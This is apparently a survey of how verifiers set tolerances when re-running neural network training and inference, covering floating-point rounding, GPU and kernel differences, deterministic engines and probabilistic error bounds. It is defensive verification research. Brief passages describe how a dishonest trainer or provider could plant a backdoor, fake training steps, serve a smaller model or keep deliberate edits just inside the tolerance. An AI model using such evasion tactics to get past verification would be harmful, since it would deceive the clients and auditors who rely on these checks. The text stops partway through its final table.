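# Setting tolerances that tell honest numerical noise from tampering when neural network computations are re-run

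## Why honest re-runs differ, and what a tolerance decides

Re-execution checks a neural network computation by running it a second time. One party, the prover, trains a network or answers queries with it, and reports some of the numbers that the computation produced. Another party, the verifier, runs the declared computation again from the same inputs, weights and settings, and compares its numbers with the reported ones. Computers round almost every result, and different chips and programs round at different points, so two parties who both follow the declared computation exactly will usually get slightly different numbers. A difference therefore doesn't prove that the prover did something else, as it would if arithmetic were exact. The verifier needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept. It will reject honest provers if the tolerance is too small, and miss tampering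 if the tolerance is too large.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a typical case. An education start-up wants to adapt Llama-70b, a language model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to its teaching material. It lacks the hardware, so it pays a trainer to do the work. The trainer could add data that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor that changes the model's answers to particular prompts, or save money by training for less time than the client paid for. A suspicious client can ask an auditor to repeat the training and compare the results.

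Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original, so some verifiers repeat only samples. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the training program's state, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The verifier picks ten segments of 50 training steps at random. For each segment, it restores the starting checkpoint, runs the same steps on the same data in the same order, and measures how far its weights end up from the recorded ones. The verifier has to start from the trainer's checkpoint because training runs that begin from different random weights reach different, equally valid results, and comparing those would not reveal tampering.

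In inference, which is the use of a finished model, the prover is usually a company that sells a model's answers over the internet. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) assumes that provider and verifier share a specification that covers the weights, the number format, the settings for choosing words and the random seed. The verifier runs the provider's prompts and answers through its own copy of the model and measures how well the copy's results agree with the provider's. There is practical demand for such checks. Tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2 found some whose use of software tools was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. At Anthropic, a bug that kept the most likely words from being chosen went undetected for weeks. Both incidents could have happened without bad faith, and a comparison of numbers cannot by itself distinguish a bug from fraud.

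### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Higham, in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, writes such a number as ±m × 2^(e−t), where e is the exponent, t is the precision, and m is a whole number of at most t binary digits. Most real numbers do not fit this form exactly, so the machine rounds them, normally to the nearest number that does. The largest relative error from one such rounding is the unit roundoff, u = 2^-t. The stored version of x is therefore x(1 + ε), where ε lies between −u and u, provided x is neither too large nor too small for the format.

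Three formats matter most for neural networks. The first two numerical columns come from Higham (2018), *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, and the last is derived from them.

| Format | Binary digits (t) | Unit roundoff (u) | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10^-3 | 0.0078 |
| fp16 | 11 | 4.88 × 10^-4 | 0.00098 |
| fp32 | 24 | 5.96 × 10^-8 | 0.00000012 |

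Rounding makes honest re-runs differ only when the two parties round in different places. A sum of three or more numbers is rounded along the way, and where that happens depends on which numbers the machine adds first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16 the next number above 1 is 1.0078125, so a sum between 1 and the midpoint, 1.00390625, rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is past the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125. If the machine adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. The two answers differ by almost 0.8%, though both are correct bf16 arithmetic.

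In fp32 the two orders give the same total for these three numbers, but the finer format reduces the problem without removing it. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in fp32, and the total changes by one unit in the last binary place, about 1.5 × 10^-8, when 0.2 comes second instead of last. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The differences grow with longer sums. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of random 64-bit numbers before adding them up. The total moved by about 2 × 10^-15 for a list of 100 numbers and by as much as 4 × 10^-13 for a million.

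### What changes the order of addition

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum that often has thousands of terms. A kernel is the program that carries out such an operation on a particular chip, and its reduction order is the order in which it adds the terms. Any order is mathematically valid, so programmers choose the fastest. A plain loop over four terms computes ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, while a processor that can do two additions at once computes (x0 + x2) + (x1 + x3) (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*). A graphics processor (GPU) does this on a much larger scale by splitting a long sum into blocks, adding up the blocks in parallel and then combining the partial sums.

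The fastest way to divide up a matrix product depends on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search picked the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices at high speed, add another difference because their internal rounding is undocumented and varies between generations. Cooper and colleagues also ran seven matrix products through NVIDIA's standard library, in nominal fp32, and none gave identical results on all three chips. Where two chips' results differed, 88–99% of the entries were different, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale.

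Even on one chip, the order of additions can change with the amount of other work. A language model server processes many customers' requests together, in batches that grow and shrink with traffic. According to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a change in the batch can bring in a different kernel, change the block sizes or split a sum into more parts, even when the request stays the same. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that calls this shifting load the primary reason nearly all language model services give varying results. The manual for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, warns in *Numerical accuracy* (2021) that a matrix product computed in a batch may not be bit-for-bit identical to the same product computed alone.

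A verifier can introduce this effect by running the model differently from the provider. The provider generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say gives three to five times the throughput. The mathematics is the same, but the matrices have different shapes, so the kernels may add numbers in a different order.

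Large models also run on several GPUs at once. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists tensor parallelism as one of the layouts that cause differences. In this layout, each GPU holds a slice of a layer and the GPUs add their partial sums together, so four GPUs group the terms differently from two. Some kernels also let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same machine can differ. Shanmugavelu and colleagues study this case at length, but according to the analysis that Willison quotes, a typical forward pass of a language model (one run from input to output) usually contains no such additions.

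Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some still change what the user sees. Schlögl and colleagues ran a classifier on the same image using three processors. Two Intel chips labelled it a shirt with confidence 0.50000011, and an AMD chip labelled it a coat with confidence 0.49999996. Language models make close choices like this repeatedly, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always chose the highest-scoring token produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

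### Why verifiers often cannot demand equality

NVIDIA's manual for its matrix software, *CUBLAS Library*, guarantees identical bits from run to run only within one version of the software and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units. Even then, the guarantee can fail when several streams of work run at once, unless the user takes extra steps. A verifier who insisted on equality would need to match the prover's chips, software, batch shapes and layout, and many verifiers cannot. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, check training done on a GPU by recomputing some of it on an ordinary processor, and conclude that requiring bit-exact agreement "would abort every honest run". Exact comparison works where both sides perform exactly the same arithmetic. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a design for a deterministic chip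 that needs no tolerance. Specially fixed or emulated kernels can also extend exact agreement to some mixed hardware. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the comparison, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights.

### The acceptance rule and its two errors

Without equality, the verifier falls back on a distance. Write y for the reported result, ŷ for the result of the re-run, d for some measure of the distance between them and δ for the tolerance. The verifier accepts if

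d(y, ŷ) ≤ δ

and rejects otherwise. The reported results that pass make up what Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, call an acceptance region. A common choice of d is the one in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026): the relative L2 error, which is the length of the difference between the two results, taken as vectors, divided by the length of the result itself. That scheme sets δ according to the number format, since bf16 runs differ more than fp32 runs do. Nguyen and colleagues divide by something else, the distance that the weights travelled during the segment. Their measure is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 when the reported endpoint is off by the segment's entire movement.

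The rule can go wrong in two ways. A false accusation is the rejection of an honest run, which happens when d exceeds δ even though the prover did what it declared. Missed fraud is the acceptance of a run that departed from the declaration, which happens when d stays at or below δ. Most papers call the first a false positive and the second a false negative, but some work on verified training counts acceptance as the positive outcome and so reverses the labels. Raising δ makes false accusations rarer and missed fraud more common. The probability of rejecting an honest run depends on the range of hardware and software that honest provers use, while the probability of accepting a dishonest one varies with what the cheat does. The same tolerance may catch a swapped model every time and a subtle edit almost never.

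Nguyen and colleagues observed both errors with a small image classifier. Their verifier set δ at ten times the largest difference it had seen when re-running its own honest training, and about 3% of honest runs still failed the re-execution check. The missed fraud was a segment in which the trainer had computed the first 35 of the 50 steps and faked the rest. Its distance was 0.58, below that verifier's δ of 0.65. Most of the cheating that got through, however, was in segments the verifier never re-ran, where the tolerance has no effect. Of 45 runs of this classifier with a tenth of the training faked, 22 passed, and in 21 of those the ten randomly drawn segments contained no faked work.

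Ge and colleagues point out that a dishonest prover can exploit any tolerance the verifier allows for honest differences by making a deliberate change just small enough to pass and repeating it at every step.

### What the verifier compares

In training, it is natural to compare the weights at the end of a segment. They depend on the starting weights, the data and every update in between, so skipped steps, altered data and tampered gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) should all change them. Some of these changes are large. Nguyen and colleagues flipped the sign of a share of the gradient entries in some runs and corrupted a share of the training data in others, and none of those runs passed the re-execution check. However, their networks had at most about 500,000 weights, far fewer than a modern language model.

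During inference the weights should stay fixed, and the verifier wants to know whether the provider used the right ones. A provider might cheat to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B but serves the much smaller 70B version, or a heavily quantized copy, whose numbers are stored in fewer bits. The verifier can check for this in the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) list what a provider might change: the precision, the compression of stored intermediate values, the weights themselves, or the system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. Each of these changes alters the activations. But the last layer's activations alone, for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to a 70-billion-weight model, would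 fill 6.7 terabytes, so Ong and colleagues store only the largest values, in compressed form, and compare those.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a limit of using activations as evidence. Activations can show that the declared model produces these values from this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could take the text from anywhere, run it through the declared model afterwards and report correct activations.

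Logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token, come one stage later. A sampling procedure uses these scores and random numbers to pick a token. Swapping or quantizing the model also shifts the logits. If the verifier also knows the random seed, it can work out which token the provider should have picked and, if the actual token differs, how far behind it scored. This makes it possible to detect sampling errors, such as a wrong temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is) or a fault like Anthropic's. One token is rarely enough to judge by, because rounding differences in an honest re-run can also change a close choice, so Karvonen and colleagues average the scores of many tokens and compare the result with a threshold.

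## Which runs count as honest, and how far apart they land

How large an honest discrepancy can be depends on what the prover promised to do. Suppose a specification fixes the weights, the inputs and the number format but leaves the hardware open. One prover runs the model on an A100, and another runs it on an H100 with a different library. Both have kept their promise, and the verifier should accept both. The honest set is the collection of results from all the runs that the specification permits. If R(S) stands for the runs that a specification S permits, and y_r for the result of run r, then

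H(S) = { y_r : r ∈ R(S) }.

Each further requirement either shrinks R(S), the set of honest runs, or leaves it unchanged. A verifier who doesn't specify the chip must accept results from every chip, but specifying the chip, kernel, library version, batch size and parallel layout may leave only one result to accept.

The tolerance δ must be at least the distance from the verifier's own result, ŷ, to the farthest member of the honest set, or some honest prover will fail. When ŷ also comes from an honest run, this distance is between half and all of the greatest distance between any two members. A verifier whose machine gives results at the edge of the set may therefore need twice the tolerance of one whose machine gives results near the middle. Nobody can try every permitted run, so researchers estimate these distances from samples.

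### Repeated runs on one machine

Even on a single GPU, the same request gives varying results when it is batched with different requests. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten exam questions 50 times, each time in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They used bf16 and four language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the difference between its highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs. The difference was below 0.01 percentage points for about 90% of these tokens, but it reached 5 points for roughly 1%.

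About 90% of these probabilities averaged below 0.1, so most could change only slightly. The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or not, but softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, shrinks changes when a probability is near 0 or 1. With only two possible tokens, whose logits are z1 and z2, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(z1 − z2)). A small change in z1 − z2 changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. A verifier who calibrates on text where the next token is obvious will underestimate how much probabilities can change where several tokens are about equally likely.

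All four chips showed nearly the same spread, and so did versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion weights. This spread measures variation within each chip, so two chips with the same spread can still centre on different values.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, counted how often repeated computations agree exactly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B in bf16 on one H200 with vLLM, an inference engine (the program that schedules requests and calls the kernels). When they submitted the same prompts alone and in various batches, 177 of 296 pairs of logit vectors were identical. When they generated a text token by token and then processed the finished text in larger pieces, as a verifier would, only 53 of 384 pairs were identical, and with Gemma-3-4B only 5 of 384. A pair counted as different if even one bit differed, so these counts don't measure how large the differences were.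 They suggest that a verifier who processes the provider's finished text in one pass should rarely expect identical logits from an engine in its default mode, even on the same kind of GPU.

### Different software on one chip

Changing the software can move a result further. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, built 30 serving systems from four inference engines, six implementations of attention (the operator that lets each token draw on earlier ones) and three GPUs. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an H100 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.4999 under the SGLang engine and 0.5622 under TensorRT-LLM, with the same attention implementation.

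Very little rounding is enough to cause a change of this size. The two probabilities correspond to a gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits of 0 in one engine and 0.25 in the other. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a difference of two steps would account for the whole change. Wimbauer and colleagues picked this question as an illustration, so it shows what can happen when the choice is close, not what typically happens.

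The main experiment by Wimbauer and colleagues shows that these differences are repeatable, which is more useful to a verifier. They trained a classifier only on the text that each system produced. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token, 113 prompts were enough for the classifier to identify the engine, the attention implementation and the GPU correctly every time. They kept each prompt at a fixed position in the batch, which removed one source of variation. But when they trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested on batches of 256, the classifier still named the engine correctly 90–99% of the time and the GPU 68–97% of the time, depending on the model. Honest runs therefore seem to form a separate cluster for each set-up, more than a single cloud around a common centre. A verifier who ran one set-up a thousand times would map its cluster well but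 learn nothing about the others.

A prover may not know which kernels ran, because the software may choose them by auto-tuning, which times several kernels just before the computation and keeps the fastest for that chip and input shape. If two kernels are about equally fast, chance may decide between them, so two runs with the same chip, library and input can add their terms in different orders. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues named auto-tuning as the root cause of the deviations they found in 2023.

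Outputs also vary with the parallel layout. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports tests that split each layer across one, two, four or eight L40S GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 or 32. For Qwen3-8B, these 12 settings gave 12 different answers to each problem from a mathematics competition, even with the same random seed. Across four models and two sets of problems, the largest differences among the top five token probabilities averaged between 0.007 and 0.031.

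### Different chips

Different chips can give different results even on a much simpler calculation than the matrix products that Cooper and colleagues tested. Wimbauer and colleagues give the example of a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1. In fp32, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. These results are 15 steps apart, where a step is the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers.

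In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) traced part of this difference to how NVIDIA's tensor cores add numbers. They fed the cores specially chosen numbers and inferred the internal steps from the results. A tensor core adds 16 products to a running total. On Ampere, the generation of the A100, it adds eight products to the total and then the other eight. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, it adds all 16 to the total at once. Both generations line up the terms with the largest one and cut off, without rounding, the digits beyond their internal precision, which is 24 bits on Ampere and 25 on Hopper.

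One extra bit can change the result. The products 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 sum to exactly 0.002. Under the rules that Badash and colleagues recovered, Ampere drops anything smaller than about 0.00195 when the sum includes 65,504, so both small terms vanish and the result is 0. Hopper keeps one more bit, which lowers the limit to about 0.00098, and its result is about 0.00195. At the start of their paper, Badash and colleagues report 0 for the same products on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, which is an Ampere chip. This is hard to reconcile with their later finding that the L40S's generation, Lovelace, adds in the same way as Ampere. A mislabelled chip or a different kernel might explain it.

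For whole language models, the effect of the chip is harder to isolate. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on A100 and L40S GPUs, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They recorded the probability of the most likely token at each position until the texts diverged. The standard deviation of this probability across settings was roughly 0.002 to 0.006 in bf16, depending on the model, the task and which settings they grouped, and less than 0.001 in fp16. In bf16 it was usually a little higher on the A100 than on the L40S, for example 0.0042 against 0.0038 for one reasoning model on competition problems. Each of these figures measures the spread among runs on one type of chip, so they don't show how far results on an A100 differ from results on an L40S.

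On Wimbauer and colleagues' World Cup question, the probability of "Yes" was 0.3775 on an A100 and 0.4999 on an H100 with the same engine. The attention implementation also differed between the two runs, so the gap can't be attributed to the chip alone.

### How to measure the spread

A calibration should hold the weights and inputs fixed, and a language model's inputs include the text generated so far. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model in bf16 on a set of mathematics problems, the outputs first differed after about 65 tokens on average. After that, the runs have different inputs, so comparing their probabilities no longer measures rounding. Yuan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both stop comparing at that point. A verifier can also compare later tokens by giving every machine the same finished text.

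It should also change one factor at a time, as results on batch size illustrate. Fu and colleagues found that variation grows as the batch grows from 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues found less variation in larger batches. These findings may not conflict, because Fu and colleagues kept the chip fixed and changed the other requests in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues pooled runs with different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Their figure for each size therefore mostly measures how much the type and number of GPUs matter at that size. A verifier can't learn from either finding what happens when only the batch size changes between the prover's run and its own.

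The effects of some factors can't be measured separately. Of the 24 possible pairs of engine and attention implementation in Wimbauer and colleagues' study, only ten work. The engine LMDeploy shares no attention implementation with the other three, so comparing it with any of them changes both the engine and the attention implementation. Auto-tuning can also change the kernel without anyone noticing, unless the verifier pins the kernel or at least records which one ran.

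If prover and verifier may each use any permitted set-up, the verifier needs to compare every pair. With n set-ups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 435 for Wimbauer and colleagues' 30 systems. Comparing each set-up only with a central reference can miss half the spread, because two set-ups may lie on opposite sides of the reference. A verifier who always re-runs on the same machine needs only the pairs that include that machine. Each set-up also needs repeated runs. Fu and colleagues chose 50, which is enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10% (the standard error is roughly σ/√(2(N − 1)) for N runs). They note, however, that more runs might have widened the observed range.

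The choice of inputs matters as much as the number of runs. Kernels often switch methods at particular sizes, so Qin and colleagues picked prompt lengths close to the limits at which an engine changes its batching, splits a prompt or shortens the span of text that attention covers. Wimbauer and colleagues searched 6,950 prompts, including yes/no questions, long texts with a number hidden inside and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times, for the smallest sets that still identified every system. For Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the remaining prompts were yes/no questions, while Qwen3-4B needed the most long texts. A verifier therefore can't assume that prompts that expose one model's differences will expose another's.

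A calibration also goes out of date. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver versions, library updates and the GPU model among the things that can change low-level arithmetic. After a driver or library update, the verifier should repeat the measurements, even for set-ups it has already covered.

### When the prover's chip was not in the calibration set

Suppose a verifier calibrates its tolerance on A100s and L40Ss, and an honest prover uses an H100. The tolerance reflects the distances between results from the first two chips, but the H100's results may cluster outside it, so the honest prover can fail. Testing more tokens makes the evidence against the prover appear stronger, because averaging removes the random part of the discrepancy and leaves the H100's systematic offset.

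The verifier could allow a wide margin for unknown chips, but a dishonest prover could use the same margin on a known chip. It could also pool honest runs from several configurations, as Karvonen and colleagues do, or calibrate each operator separately, as Yao and colleagues do, but neither approach covers a chip that nobody ran. It is safer to list the supported chips in the specification and treat a result from any other chip as untested until someone has made honest runs on it. That can be difficult because, as Wimbauer and colleagues point out, outsiders can't build reference systems for the proprietary software at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

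If the tolerance depends on the chip, the prover also has a reason to name whichever chip has the widest one. Fingerprinting can partly check that claim. Wimbauer and colleagues' classifier always recognised the GPU at temperature zero, but with random sampling its average accuracy fell to 78% at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, where guessing would give 33%. These results also require reference runs on the chip being identified. In a separate test, Wimbauer and colleagues left one component, such as the A100, out of the training data and tested only on systems that contained it. The classifier recognised the engine more reliably than the other remaining components.

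### When the honest set shrinks to one result

If the specification fixes everything that affects rounding, every honest run gives the same bits. The verifier can then set δ to zero, and any difference means that someone departed from the specification, whether on purpose or by mistake.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab took a large step in this direction in 2025 with batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch or on its position in the batch. An ordinary kernel may split a long sum among several processor cores when the batch is small, to keep them all busy. A batch-invariant kernel computes each request independently and keeps each sum on one core, so the order of addition stays the same however busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and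 Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists matrix multiplication, attention and RMSNorm (a step that rescales activations) among the operators whose kernels He and colleagues replaced.

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer modes built on this idea. Qin and colleagues tested them on one H200 in bf16. The table shows how many comparisons had identical logits. FA3 and Triton are two attention implementations, and "split prompt" means that the engine processed a prompt in pieces of different sizes.

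| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Split prompt | Generated vs. re-processed text | Reused stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma-3-4B | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Gemma-3-4B | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

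The guarantee of a "deterministic mode" depends on the model and on what the engine is doing. SGLang's Triton version uses one algorithm to process a prompt and another to generate text, which explains why 381 of 384 comparisons failed. In Gemma, some layers look only at a limited stretch of recent text. FA3 uses the longest text in the batch to decide whether that limit applies, and the decision affects how it divides up the work. Other customers' requests can therefore still change the result. A verifier who sets δ to zero because the provider declared a deterministic mode could wrongly accuse an honest provider of Gemma.

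Honest runs can also differ because of the order in which partial sums from several GPUs are added. *CoRun* notes that in the usual ring method, this order depends on a number's position in the tensor. In the tests with 12 settings, batch-invariant kernels gave identical results for all batch sizes on one GPU, and also on two, but the one-GPU results differed from the two-GPU results. With four or eight GPUs, batch size still affected the results, probably because the order of addition can change the total only when there are more than two partial sums. If the one- and two-GPU layouts each give one answer and the four- and eight-GPU layouts each give three, there are eight different answers, close to the average of 7.87 that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports for Qwen3-8B on the competition problems.

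That paper's solution is to add the terms in a fixed binary tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the work. All 12 settings then gave the same answer. The researchers repeated the test on a second type of GPU but compared only runs on the same type, so the prover must still declare the chip. Requests took 22–63% longer than with ordinary kernels. Batch-invariant kernels alone can also be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch in which one request needed deterministic results, which forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

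Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that selects its kernels in advance and doesn't change them with the workload. They wrote machine-checked proofs that batching, prompt splitting and the reuse of stored values leave the logits unchanged, and all 5,488 of their test comparisons on seven models matched. The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. The guarantee holds only if the weights, number format, kernel settings, compiler version and hardware stay the same, so the prover must declare them all. It also doesn't show that the results are right, since, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

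All these methods require the verifier to have the same kind of chip as the prover. Hawkeye removes that requirement for matrix products. Badash and colleagues turned the rules they had recovered into a program that imitates a tensor core on an ordinary processor, in fp16, bf16 and an 8-bit format. Its results matched those of real Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace chips bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The program is slow, but an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once.

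The result of a large matrix product depends on the GPU, on the order in which the kernel feeds small blocks to the tensor core, and on whether the kernel splits the sum. Badash and colleagues say that the verifier only needs to know which GPU the prover used, and they treat the rest as a software matter that a fixed order can settle. In practice, then, the prover would have to declare the kernel as well. Other software already reproduces GPU functions that act on one number at a time. Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolution (the main operator in many image networks) and chips from other manufacturers to future work, and they have not yet built their simulated products into a complete model. Until someone does, a verifier could use Hawkeye to demand exact equality for individual matrix products but would still need a tolerance for the network's final output.

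## Rounding error bounds: the largest difference arithmetic allows

A rounding error bound covers even runs that nobody has measured, because it depends on the number format, the data and the length of the computation rather than on the particular chip. With such a bound, a verifier could accept an honest prover on a chip that nobody has calibrated, provided the chip rounds the way the bound assumes. However, the resulting tolerance is wide for a single operator and too wide to be useful for a whole network.

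### The worst case for one sum

Every entry of a matrix product is an inner product, s = x_1·y_1 + … + x_n·y_n. Suppose the machine adds from left to right. It first rounds x_1·y_1, which gives x_1·y_1·(1 + ε) with |ε| ≤ u. At each later step it rounds a new product, adds it to the running total and rounds the total. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, expand these steps and find that each term is multiplied by one factor of the form (1 + ε) for every rounding it goes through. The first term goes through the most roundings, one for its multiplication and n − 1 for the additions, which makes n. Other orders of addition can change the number of factors on each term, but no term has more than n.

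The product of n such factors is at most (1 + u)^n, which is no larger than 1/(1 − nu) as long as nu is below 1. It therefore differs from 1 by at most

γ_n = nu / (1 − nu).

Write A for the sum of the absolute terms, |x_1·y_1| + … + |x_n·y_n|, and ŝ for the computed sum. Adding up the largest possible errors of all the terms gives the worst-case bound:

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_n · A.

In fp32, u is 2^-24, so for n = 4,096 (2^12), nu is 2^-12 and γ_n is about 2.4 × 10^-4. The computed result therefore differs from the exact answer by at most about 0.024% of A, whatever the order of addition.

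If the order of additions is left open, the verifier has to allow for the longest possible chain of additions. A specification that fixes the order can make the bound much smaller. If the machine adds the terms in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on, each term goes through one multiplication and only 12 additions. The bound then uses γ_13, about 7.7 × 10^-7, which is some 300 times smaller than the factor for an open order.

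### A smaller bound for errors that behave randomly

An error as large as γ_n · A requires nearly every rounding error to be as large as possible and to push the result in the same direction. Usually some push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel. Numerical analysts have long used a rule of thumb that replaces n in such bounds with its square root. Higham and Mary (2019) gave this rule a rigorous basis in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* by treating the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero.

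Their proof takes the logarithm of the string of factors, which turns a product into a sum of n small terms, each of size about u or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a sum is likely to stray: the chance that it exceeds λ√n·u is at most about 2·exp(−λ²/2), for any λ the user picks. Undoing the logarithm replaces γ_n with

γ̃_n(λ) = exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

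which is close to λ√n·u when that number is small. For 4,096 terms in fp32 and λ = 4, it is 4 × 64 × 2^-24, or about 1.5 × 10^-5. That is a sixteenth of the worst-case figure.

The probability that the bound fails for a single term's string of factors is at most 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2), or 0.00067 at λ = 4. But the argument needs the bound to hold for all n strings, so Higham and Mary multiply by n, which gives 2.7 for 4,096 terms. This limit guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. With λ = 6, the limit for all 4,096 terms drops to 0.00012, and the error bound rises to 2.3 × 10^-5.

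Later proofs removed the factor n from the failure probability and needed weaker assumptions. Ipsen and Zhou bound the total error as a whole, as do Higham and Mary in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* (2020). Both proofs replace independence of the errors with mean independence, a weaker condition under which the expected value of the next error is zero whatever the earlier errors were. The failure probability at λ = 4 is 0.00067, or about 1 in 1,500, however long the sum. Both proofs assume left-to-right addition, which GPUs rarely use. Shi's *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) presents a tool that computes such bounds for whole operators. It covers other orders by noting that any order needs at most n additions and that no partial sum can exceed A by more than accumulated rounding. Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic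 Backward Error Analysis*, extend the use of mean independence to matrix products and linear systems, though the factor n returns to the failure probability. They also prove that one form of stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, always satisfies mean independence.

A verifier usually checks many sums at once, and each additional sum raises the chance that at least one fails. It can keep the total failure probability below p for N sums by setting λ = √(2·ln(2N/p)). For a million sums and p = one in a million, λ is about 7.5, so the tolerance is less than twice that for a single sum at λ = 4.

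In tests, errors stayed well within the bound. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 fp32 inner products of random numbers between 0 and 1, and even with λ = 1 the bound failed only once. They also factorised 1,139 matrices from real applications, and λ = 1 was too small for two of them. They had first set aside 25 other matrices whose errors exceeded even the worst-case bound, because some numbers had become too small for the format. The worst-case bound also depends on an assumption, since the standard analysis requires that no numbers become this small.

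For numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the error relative to A did not grow with n. According to the 2020 paper, this is because the partial sums stay small when positive and negative terms balance, which keeps the rounding errors small too. Many sums in neural networks mix signs in this way, which helps explain why Yao and colleagues measured differences between GPUs 100 to 1,000 times smaller than their theoretical bounds for transformers.

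### The same sum with a 16-bit total

If the machine keeps the running total in a 16-bit format, the bounds for 4,096 terms change completely.

| Format of the running total | nu | Worst-case bound, as a multiple of A | Probabilistic bound, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.000015 |
| fp16 | 2 | void | 0.13 |
| bf16 | 16 | void | 1.9 |

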